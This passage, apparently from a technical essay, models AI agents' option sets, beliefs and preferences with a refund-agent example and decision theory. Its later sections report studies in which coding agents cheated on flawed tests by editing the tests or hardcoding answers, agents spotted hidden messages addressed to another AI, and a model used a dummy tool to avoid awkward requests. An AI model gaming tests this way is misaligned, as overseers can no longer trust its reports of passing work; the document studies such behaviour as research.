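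This notation can describe the refund agent's mistake, because a refund may be an option in the trees the agent believes in and not in the real one. The belief operator is too strong, though. It requires the option to exist in every tree the agent considers possible, and an agent with a credence of 0.95 considers some in which the tool is broken. The logic's probability operator fits better:

PROB(OPTIONAL(◇done(refund))) = 0.95

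The logic lacks an execution rule. It has a formula for an event that has been done but none for a failed attempt.

The gap between choosing and doing is the subject of *modified-action Markov decision processes*, which Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, introduced for cases where a supervisor, a safety rule or a damaged motor changes what an agent does. They add to the ordinary Markov decision process a selection function, P_A(a | π, s). This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, is π. For the refund agent, we can build such a function from the choice rule and the execution rule:

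P_A(a | π, s) = Σ π(x | s) · E(a | x, s)

The sum runs over the outputs x, and E(a | x, s) is the probability that x leads to the executed action a, regardless of what message comes back. Langlois and Everitt's function is more general because it can depend on the whole policy. For instance, a supervisor might simulate how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act here.

Many learning algorithms, including Q-learning, look for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The selection function, which describes how the agent's actions are modified, does not appear in this equation. An agent whose learned values satisfy the equation therefore behaves as if nobody ever modified its actions.

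Suppose a harness turns 90 per cent of an agent's refund requests into escalations and always carries out its requests for store credit. The learner assigns each reward to the action carried out, so it records 10 for refunding when a refund goes through and 6 for escalating when the harness escalates instead. It therefore values refunds at 10, store credit at 8 and escalation at 6, and keeps requesting refunds. Those requests earn an average reward of only 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 6 = 6.4, while requests for store credit would earn 8.

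This is the same mistake as describing an option as "refund the purchase", and it has the same remedy. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning does take the modification into account if the learner records the action it selected rather than the modified one, and if the modification depends only on what the agent selects in that state. Their result concerns what algorithms learn in the long run, so it doesn't show that a deployed language model will ignore a refusal it can read. But it does give a forecaster a reason to fit the choice rule to logs of outputs rather than logs of completed actions.

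By contrast, a learner that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward accounts for every modification. A version of the Sarsa algorithm that learns from executed actions accounts for future modifications but not the present one.

*Mechanised causal graphs* help with a related question, which is whether the agent knows that the link between its choice and the result has changed. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain them with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so its actual position matches its choice with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

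0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

and choosing left with probability 0.3. The graph has one set of nodes for the choice, the position and the reward, and another for the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. An arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule means that the mouse would choose differently if it learned that the ice had changed.

If the ice changes so that the mouse ends up where it intended only 25 per cent of the time, and the mouse learns this before settling on a rule, it goes left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.7. Kenton and colleagues call this a *pre-policy* intervention. In a *post-policy* intervention, the mouse doesn't know about the change, so it keeps going right and gets the cheese with probability 0.3. The company made a post-policy intervention on the refund agent when it revoked the credential without changing the tool's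 description, so the agent made the same choice but got a different result.

Kenton and colleagues redraw modified-action processes in this way, with one node for the agent's decision and another for the action that may replace it. They also note that a trained policy usually won't adapt to such a change without retraining, so they count the training process as part of the agent. The refund agent is a less clear case because its language model stays fixed, but the agent can still read an error message and behave differently at the next step. This adaptation is the update in the five-part model.

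*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) presents a logic for changes in what an agent can do. It uses a function d(a, v) that lists the actions available to agent a in state v, with operators that grant or revoke actions. Revoking the credential would remove the refund from this list. An extension covers what agents know about the actions they have and lack, but it is less suited to the refund agent's error because knowledge can't be false. The agent doesn't know that it can no longer issue the refund, but it also mistakenly believes that it can, and representing that belief requires a credence.

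### Tools the agent may discover

A represented set can grow during a run. Suppose the refund agent can also search for tools, and the search catalogue includes the database tool. The agent has never heard of this tool, so it can't work out the value of finding it, but it may still suspect that there are tools it doesn't know about.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give such an agent two extra numbers. One is ξ(a), its credence that action a will turn up something it can't foresee, and the other is v*, its best guess at what a surprise would be worth. The value of an action is then

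ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its ordinary value)

An earlier model by Karni and Vierø (2016) also gives agents beliefs about discovering consequences they can't yet describe, and assigns those consequences a utility.

Let v* be 7.5 for the refund agent, and let a fruitless search lead to late escalation, worth 5.5. After the refund call has failed, searching is worth

7.5ξ + 5.5(1 − ξ) = 5.5 + 2ξ

This is more than 6 if ξ is above 0.25. With ξ at 0.4, the search is worth 6.3, compared with 6 for escalating and 4.95 for calling the refund tool again, so the agent searches. It would not have searched at the first step, when searching would only have delayed a refund call worth 9.64. The error prompts the search by making the familiar options look worse. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø observe the same pattern in their model, where novelty becomes attractive only when the known options are expected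 to yield little.

The execution rule determines whether the search succeeds. If the catalogue returns the database tool for only 10 per cent of such searches, then in 1,000 conversations with a dead credential, about 100 agents find the tool and 900 escalate late, even though each agent estimated its chance of success at 40 per cent. A fruitless search should also lower ξ. If ξ falls to 0.2, a second search is worth 5.9 and the agent gives up.

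An agent that finds the tool adds the database call to its represented set. Suppose that the description gives it a credence of 0.9 that the call will work. With 8 for store credit and 4 for a failed call, the database call is worth 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 4 = 7.6. The agent makes the call, and the customer gets store credit. (The search has already cost the agent some time, but that lowers all its remaining options equally.)

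*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proves that, under certain conditions on the agent's preferences, discovering a new action leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. The paper defines a state of the world as a complete list of what each action would lead to. With two actions and two possible consequences there are four states, and a third action makes eight, because each old state splits in two. After one error, the refund agent has a credence of 0.16 that the refund tool works and 0.84 that it doesn't. Learning about the database tool splits each of these possibilities according to whether that tool works, but the ratio of 0.16 to 0.84 stays the same.

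A new consequence, by contrast, adds states and lowers the probability of every old one by the same proportion. If the agent now gives a credence of 0.2 to the refund tool paying out in store credit, its older credences fall from 0.16 and 0.84 to 0.128 and 0.672.

The theory doesn't determine the new credences, such as 0.9 for the database call or 0.2 for the payout, so the forecaster has to measure them or estimate them from the tool's description. The fixed ratio also applies only when the agent learns nothing else. If the search result also mentions that the payment key has expired, the agent gains ordinary evidence against the refund tool as well as a new option. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) combines the two steps, expanding what the agent is aware of and then conditioning on the evidence. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) also allows a discovery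 to rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

If agents can search repeatedly, we can ask whether they will find the tool eventually. Halpern, Rong and Saxena, in their Markov decision processes with unawareness, write D(1, t) for the probability that attempt number t finds a new action, given that one remains and all earlier attempts have failed. Leaving aside some trivial cases, they prove that a decision maker can learn to act almost optimally only if the sum

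D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

grows without limit. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1), the sum does grow without limit. The chance of 99 fruitless searches in a row is 1 in 100, and it continues to fall towards zero. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite. The chance of 99 fruitless searches is then 101 in 200, and however long the search lasts it never falls below one half.

How D changes after a failed attempt depends on the kind of search. When someone feels for the button on a new phone, each failure leaves less of the surface to try, so the chance of success rises. When someone fails to find a proof, they may come to suspect that there isn't one, and the chance may fall. Picking tools at random from a fixed catalogue gives a constant chance, which is enough to guarantee success eventually. But a customer-service conversation has room for only a few searches, so the chance on the first attempt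 matters more to a forecaster than that guarantee.

An agent may also never search. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø describe a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises each day as expected, so the tribe never discovers its mistake. They call this a *steady state*, in which the agent's beliefs make an action look best and the results of that action never change those beliefs. A refund agent with only 0.1 credence that its refund tool works, when it does work, is in a steady state because it always escalates and the escalation always goes as expected.

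However, false beliefs don't always lead to stable behaviour. In another of their examples, an agent is sure that one of two actions pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay off half the time. Whichever action the agent tries looks like the worse one, so it keeps switching between them for ever.

Both examples assume that the agent remembers what happened earlier. Many deployed agents start each conversation with no memory of previous ones unless the harness saves notes for them. Without such notes, the refund agent's credence returns to 0.95 for every new customer, so the model predicts that the agent will make the same failed call again the next day.

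### Signs of a wrong model

A forecaster can check the model against logs that the fitting didn't use. Different mismatches point to different parts.

| Sign in the logs | Part to suspect | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never attempts a predicted action | Represented set or credences | Mention the tool neutrally, then supply evidence that it works |
| The agent makes calls that nobody predicted | Represented set | Look for the tool in search results, error messages and the agent's habits from training |
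| The agent repeats a failing call | Update | Change the wording or position of the error |
| The agent chooses as predicted but the results differ | Execution rule | Repeat the test calls with the agent's own permissions |

The absence of an action is evidence against the model only if the model predicted that the action would probably have occurred by now. If the model predicts a database call in 10 per cent of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so the model is probably wrong. If it predicts a call in 1 per cent of conversations, the chance is 61 per cent, and the absence is weak evidence. The error may also be in the utilities assigned to the agent, because an agent can represent an action and expect it to work but place little value on the result.

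The forecaster should reserve a small probability for unpredicted calls, because a single one can be a stray sample. If a call recurs, the forecaster should add it to the represented set, even if the tool doesn't exist. In that case, the call's execution probability is zero.

Woo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of trials. Such repetition alone doesn't prove that the agents had stopped learning from errors. With the credential dead and β at 1, the refund model predicts that an agent that updates its credence after errors will make three or more calls in 3 per cent of conversations if it expects working tools to fail 1 per cent of the time, and in 41 per cent if it expects them to fail 20 per cent of the time. An agent that expects 1 per cent failures but never updates its credence of 0.95 would do so in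 93 per cent.

The rate at which the agent retries after each successive error is a better test. Whatever failure rate the agent expects from a working tool, its retry rate should fall with every error, as long as the errors are alike. If the retry rate stays level or rises, changing the credences won't fix the model, and the forecaster needs a separate term for the agent's tendency to repeat calls.

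Sorting the responses more finely than "retried" and "stopped" also helps. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of agents that set up research software, distinguishes agents that inspect logs or files after a failed command, change the command before trying again, loop without meaningful change, or give up. It puts exact retries in a residual category. A corrected call is a different output from the failed one and has its own chance of success. An agent that fixes a date format and tries again may therefore be updating sensibly, even if the new call also fails and a simple count records a second failure with the same tool.

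## Inferring what the agent wants when its options are uncertain

The refund model has so far taken the agent's utilities as given. A modeller usually has to infer a real agent's utilities from its behaviour. Economists call this revealed preference, and AI researchers who infer a person's goals from behaviour call it reward inference. In both fields, the result depends on which options the modeller thinks the agent had.

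### What a choice reveals

The usual starting point is the softmax rule, which researchers in this area call the *Boltzmann rule* after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. (Many of them multiply expected utility by β instead of dividing by it, so that a high β means little noise.) An agent that follows the rule chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(EU/β). When we compare two options, the denominator cancels:

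ln[Pr(A) / Pr(B)] = [EU(A) − EU(B)] / β

A modeller can estimate the left side, the log-odds, by counting choices. The right side is the difference in expected utility, measured in units of noise. Doubling β and all the utilities leaves every probability the same, so the modeller can't estimate the two separately from choices and may as well set β to 1.

The same choice can support different inferences, depending on which options the agent considered. Suppose a modeller knows that escalation is worth 6 to the agent and thinks store credit is equally likely to be worth 8 or 4. The agent escalates. If it was choosing between the two, its probability of escalating was 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, with store credit worth 8, and about 0.88 with store credit worth 4. The modeller should then be about 88 per cent confident that the agent values store credit at 4. But if the agent considered only escalation,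 it would have escalated in either case, and the modeller has learned nothing about the value of store credit.

### One hundred refund cases

Suppose the shop has records of 100 conversations in which the refund tool was down and the agent knew it. The agent escalated 88 times and gave store credit 12 times. If it considered both options every time, the log-odds favour escalation by

ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99

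Now suppose that store credit came to mind in only 15 of the conversations, perhaps because a tool's result happened to mention the database. The agent gave store credit in 12 of these and escalated in 3. In the other 85 it thought only of escalating, so they contain no information about which it prefers. The log-odds now favour store credit by

ln(12/3) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The inferred preference has reversed, although the records are the same.

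To turn these figures into a utility for store credit, the modeller also needs the agent's credence that the database call will work. If that credence is 0.9 and a failed call is worth 4 as before, store credit is worth about 4.0 on the first reading, which is no more than a failed call, and about 7.8 on the second.

The records don't show which reading is right. Let κ be the share of conversations in which store credit comes to mind, and q the share of those in which the agent chooses it. The records determine only the product, κq = 0.12. Every κ from 0.12 to 1 fits them equally well, and the agent prefers store credit if κ is below 0.24. With another thousand conversations of the same kind, we could estimate κq more precisely, but we still couldn't separate κ from q.

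Even a modeller who knew that κ was 0.15 would have only 15 informative cases. With 12 choices out of 15, a 95 per cent confidence interval for q runs from about 0.52 to 0.96, so it is fairly clear that the agent prefers store credit, but not how strongly. Finding those 15 cases is also hard. The modeller could search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of store credit, but if the agent mainly mentions it when about to choose it, the search will miss cases in which the agent considered and rejected it. If there were really 30 cases, the agent chose store credit in 12 and escalation in 18, and the log-odds favour escalation again, by ln(18/12) ≈ 0.41.

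### Assuming the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this mistake in robots that learn what people want by observing them. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. The same shelf has a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

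Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four 20-by-20 grids, with lava in some squares, to test the effects of assuming the wrong set of options. The simulated person chose the best path from her set of options. The robot then used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann rule to infer how she felt about lava and each extra step, once using her true set and once using a wrong one. It planned its own path from each result. *Regret* is the reward the robot lost by relying on the wrong set, and it is negative when the mistake helped. The researchers also measured whether the mistake made the robot overconfident or underconfident in its beliefs.

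They defined five classes of mistake by how the two sets were related and whether the best option was in both sets or only in the robot's. They ran each class 24 times, six times in each grid, with randomly generated sets.

| Class | Set the robot assumed | Best option | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's set | In both sets | Too confident | 0.04 |
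| A2 | The person's set and more | In both sets | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly the same as the person's | In both sets | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's set and more | Only in the robot's set | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly the same as the person's | Only in the robot's set | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In this class, the path the person chose can be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. The robot then infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when she actually dislikes both.

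A modeller could make the same error about the refund agent. Suppose the agent considers escalating the case, worth 6, and closing it without action, worth 2, and chooses to escalate. The modeller wrongly assumes that it was choosing between escalation, store credit at 8 and a replacement kettle at 9. Escalation is the worst of these three, but the modeller concludes that it is the agent's favourite. If the modeller had also included closing the case, they would at least have concluded correctly that the agent prefers escalating to closing. For reasons like this, Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too large a set than too small a one.

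That advice doesn't help with the 100 refund cases. A larger set protects the robot only if the person had at least two options, so that the set includes something worse than her choice. When the agent has only escalation in mind, it has no worse option for the larger set to include. If we assume that the agent always considered store credit, we treat each of the 85 uninformative escalations as evidence that it disfavors store credit.

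A single extra option can mislead the robot. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's set also contained a path that avoided the lava. The person never considered that path and chose a long one through lava. The robot's beliefs became less certain than they should have been, with an entropy change of −0.614 (entropy measures how spread out beliefs are), and its regret was 0.666.

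Freedman and colleagues also prove that mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that swapping the person's and the robot's option sets always gives an equally likely pair, and that the person would choose the same option from either set. Each loss is then matched by an equal gain when the sets are swapped, so the expected regret is zero. This explains the matching figures for A1 and A2. The second assumption fails for an agent that would give store credit if it thought of it, because its choice depends on which set it has. The first tends to fail when a modeller copies the option set from a long list of tools, because the errors will mostly be tools the agent overlooked.

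These were simulated people who always chose their best option, so the amounts of regret don't predict how badly a modeller will misjudge a language model. But the reasoning depends only on Bayes' rule, so it also applies when a person observes an AI agent. It also suggests caution about choosing an option set because it yields confident conclusions. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers people's beliefs and goals, adding variables to its model when the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for the added complexity. Using that criterion to choose option sets would be risky, because leaving out options the agent considered can make the conclusions look more certain than they should.

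### Separating attention from preference

Economists have the same problem with consumers, who often don't consider everything on sale. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined how households chose the deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, on their car collision insurance. The model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if they had considered a limited set of deductibles. The method allows for a range of possible option sets and finds the range of preferences consistent with them. Similarly, a modeller who can show that store credit comes to mind in at least half of the refund cases doesn't need the exact figure to infer that the agent prefers escalation, because κq = 0.12 then implies that q is at most 0.24.

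Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give a model in which the randomness comes entirely from attention. The options that come to mind form the *consideration set*, and the agent always chooses the best of them. Each option a comes to mind with its own probability, γ(a), independently of the others. The probability of choosing a from a menu is then

p(a) = γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b))

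where the product runs over every option b on the menu that the agent prefers to a. So the agent chooses a if a comes to mind and nothing better does. If nothing comes to mind, it takes a default action, such as leaving the shop. For the refund agent, the default could be to apologise and do nothing else.

Two opposite preferences fit the 100 refund cases. The agent may prefer store credit but think of it only 12 per cent of the time, while nearly always thinking of escalation. Or it may prefer escalation but think of it only 88 per cent of the time, while nearly always thinking of store credit. Removing an option distinguishes these two explanations, as the table shows.

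| Options | If the agent prefers store credit | If the agent prefers escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% escalation, 12% credit | 88% escalation, 12% credit |
| Escalation only | 100% escalation | 88% escalation, 12% default |
| Store credit only | 12% credit, 88% default | 100% credit |

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, removing an option never affects the probability of choosing a better one, but it raises the probability of choosing a worse one. Under the softmax rule, removing any option raises the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if their model is correct, choices from every possible menu uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities.

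The modeller can even measure attention without knowing the ranking, by recording how often the agent takes the default when it has two options. With three options a, b and c,

γ(a) = 1 − √[d(a, b) · d(a, c) / d(b, c)]

where d(a, b) is the probability of the default when the options are a and b. Let a be escalation, b store credit and c a replacement. If the agent takes the default 6 per cent of the time with a and b, 8 per cent with a and c, and 48 per cent with b and c, then γ(a) is 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. The same method gives 0.4 for store credit and 0.2 for a replacement.

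In this model, the agent's most frequent choice may not be its favourite. Suppose it ranks store credit first, a replacement second and escalation third, and thinks of them 40, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. Without the replacement, it escalates in 0.9 · 0.6 = 54 per cent of cases and gives credit in 40 per cent. When the shop adds replacements, escalation falls to 0.9 · 0.6 · 0.2 = 10.8 per cent, while store credit stays at 40. A modeller who took frequency as a measure of preference would wrongly conclude that the agent had switched from preferring escalation to preferring store credit.

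The weak point is the assumption that the attention an option gets doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. Language models sometimes overlook a tool because the list is long or another tool comes first. Manzini and Mariotti show that if attention can vary with the menu without restriction, the model fits every possible set of choices and so has no explanatory power. Attention may also depend on preferences. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models options that bring other options to mind, and shows that if preferences influence this process, the agent can make choices that no model with preference-independent attention can explain.

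*A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) compares two ways to estimate people's preferences when their options are unknown. It starts from the result that including options a person didn't have biases the estimates in a standard logit model (the economists' version of softmax), and that more data doesn't remove the bias.

The first approach is to *integrate over* the possible option sets, which means estimating how likely each set is and averaging the predictions:

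Pr(choice) = Σ Pr(choice | set) · Pr(set)

For the refund agent, this could be 0.15 · 0.8 + 0.85 · 0 = 0.12. The approach estimates attention as well as preferences, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of options. An agent with 12 tools has 4,095 sets of at least one tool. The approach also requires evidence about which options the agent considers, ideally from something that affects attention but not preference. For example, the shop could mention the database in a randomly chosen half of its system messages. Customer requests for store credit would be a poor substitute because they draw the agent's attention to store credit and also give it a reason to prefer that option.

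The second approach is to *difference out* the unknown sets by comparing only options that the person must have had in mind. This works in a logit model because the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is in the set. Crawford and colleagues suggest using past purchases to identify these options. If a shopper's option set is stable, it includes every chocolate bar she ever buys. If it grows over time, it includes the bars she has bought so far. This approach requires less data but can't be used to learn about attention. It also works poorly for a forgetful agent, because a database call in yesterday's conversation doesn't show that the agent has the database in mind today. *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) fixes an error in one of their formulas for this approach, so a modeller should use the corrected version.

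### Experiments that change the options

Researchers studying an AI agent can change its options and run the same case again, which gives them an advantage over economists. However, the researchers usually have to tell the agent about a new option, and the wording may also change what the agent believes or how it interprets the task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that passing the tests required cheating. The agents had several attempts, with feedback after each failure. When the researchers let them end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for its o3 model. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The agents previously couldn't leave the feedback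 loop, so this change gave them a new action. But the researchers also told them when to use it, and an agent that has ended its run can no longer cheat, so the fall doesn't measure only how much the agents wanted to leave.

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions and the agents' access separately. On a simpler set of tasks, changing only the instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent, when it was told to pass all the tests, to 1 per cent, when it was told to stop if a test was flawed. How an agent interprets its task can therefore matter as much as which options it has. Making the test files read-only removed an option, and this worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing the tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test.

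In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a new option, a tool for reporting faults. Eight models worked on nine coding problems with faulty tests, five times each in every condition. Some conditions included the tool, some included a written policy against cheating, and some included both. The table shows the share of each condition's 360 runs in which the agent cheated by editing the tests or hardcoding an answer.

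| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool alone reduced the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.14, and the policy alone by 4.10. If their effects were independent, the two together would reduce the odds by a factor of about 8.8, but the actual factor was 9.2. So the tool seems to have helped about as much with the policy as without it.

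It is less clear why the tool helped. Agents could already report a fault in the answer they submitted, so the tool only made reporting easier and more prominent. Agents also often showed concern about the tests without reporting it. Across all conditions, this concern appeared in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3 per cent of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8 per cent. The tool's instructions also described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", which Gomez acknowledges mixes the option with advice about choosing it. A short instruction against cheating, with no tool or policy document, reduced cheating to 16.9 per cent, close to the 15.0 per cent with the tool. The advice may therefore explain much of the tool's effect, and a neutral description of the tool would test this.

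An instruction can also draw attention to an option the agent already had. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with risky tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. One version of the instructions didn't mention quitting, one mentioned that the agent could quit, and one also listed situations in which it must. Under all three versions, the agent could quit by giving a final answer that explained why it was stopping.

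| Model | Quit rate when the instructions mention quitting | Quit rate when they also say when to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The agents in both columns had read about quitting, so unawareness probably doesn't explain the difference between the columns. The rules probably changed how the agents interpreted the task, and perhaps how risky they thought it was. Mentioning quitting may have been enough to add it to the options the agents represented, but the study gives no quit rates for the version that didn't mention it. GPT-5 may also have quit rarely because it had little need to, since its safety score was already well above the other models' in the version that didn't mention quitting.

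*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which four models looked up facts on a simulated notice board. The board contained messages addressed to another AI, some in a simple cipher. The agents' tools stayed the same throughout, and always included one for notifying the user. Adding one sentence asking the agent to report such messages raised the share of runs with a notice about an enciphered message by 53.1 percentage points for harmless messages and 54.7 for harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol went from giving no notices to giving notice in every run, while Qwen 3.5's share rose by only 16 to 25 points. The sentence may have made the agents look harder, recognise more messages or be more willing to report them, and Guey and colleagues say the effect combines all three. A modeller who explained the difference by preferences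 alone would assume that agents with and without the added sentence had noticed the same messages.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable with two versions of the instructions but the same seven action labels, which included escalating to a human, refusing and stopping. Fable escalated and then stopped under one version, but tended to stop directly under the other, which told it to stop if the tests were logically flawed. The second result doesn't show that Fable dislikes escalating, because it was following an instruction.

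The way an experimenter offers nominally the same option can affect whether a model takes it. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question, inserted after a reply, about whether they wanted to leave. On real conversations, the models left in 0.28 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the method. After adjusting for false alarms and for other models having written the earlier replies, the researchers estimated the true range at 0.06 to 7 per cent. The methods also differed in which conversations the models left, so no single "desire to leave" explains the results.

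One reason may be that the question makes the model consider leaving at that moment, whereas a model can lose track of a tool described at the start of a long conversation. The model's beliefs also matter. The researchers told the models that leaving would have no effect on the current conversation, but Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called the exit tool 5 to 15 times before giving up. To control for the presence of a tool, they also gave this model one that only produced a random word. The model used it to avoid answering awkward requests, so a control tool can itself become an option.

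A preference inferred for one model may not apply to other models in the same family. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how readily models hand a decision to a human instead of acting on their own prediction. The models' implicit thresholds for handing over a decision differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini.

### A procedure for the modeller

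A modeller who doesn't know the agent's option set can start with a few plausible candidates. One might contain every listed tool, another only the calls that appear in the logs, and a third the actions the agent names when asked an open question. If the agent seems to consider an option only some of the time, the modeller can try several values for how often it does. The modeller can then estimate the agent's preferences under each assumption and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

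The table does this for the 100 refund cases. Its last column assumes that the agent prefers store credit to doing nothing.

| How often store credit comes to mind | Inferred preference (log-odds) | Store credit if nothing changes | After a neutral mention | After removing escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Escalation, by 1.99 | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| 30% of cases | Escalation, by 0.41 | 12% | 40% | 30% |
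| 15% of cases | Store credit, by 1.39 | 12% | 80% | 15% |

All three assumptions give the same forecast if the shop changes nothing, so the modeller can report that forecast with some confidence. The first two also imply that the agent prefers escalation, but the third doesn't, so the modeller should report that preference as unsettled. The forecasts differ widely if the shop changes the agent's options, so those changes would be useful experiments.

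Suppose the modeller runs 20 new conversations with a neutral mention of the database tool, and the agent gives store credit in 15. This result is about 135 times as likely if the agent originally considered store credit in 15 per cent of cases as if it did so in 30 per cent. The result is far less likely still if the agent always considered it.

Mentioning store credit might also have acted as a hint, making the agent seem keener on it than it is. Removing the escalation tool provides a check, because the new instructions don't draw attention to store credit. If the agent now gives store credit in about 15 per cent of cases, the results of both experiments fit the original records. The agent would think of store credit in 15 per cent of cases and choose it in 80 per cent of those, which gives the recorded rate of 0.15 · 0.8 = 0.12.

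If the agent gives store credit in 40 per cent of cases without the escalation tool, the product is 0.32, far above 0.12, so at least one of the changes has done more than alter the options. The agent may have searched harder for alternatives once it couldn't escalate, or it may have taken the mention as encouragement. Mentioning a useless tool would again test for encouragement, and checking the logs would show whether the agent searched more before it acted.
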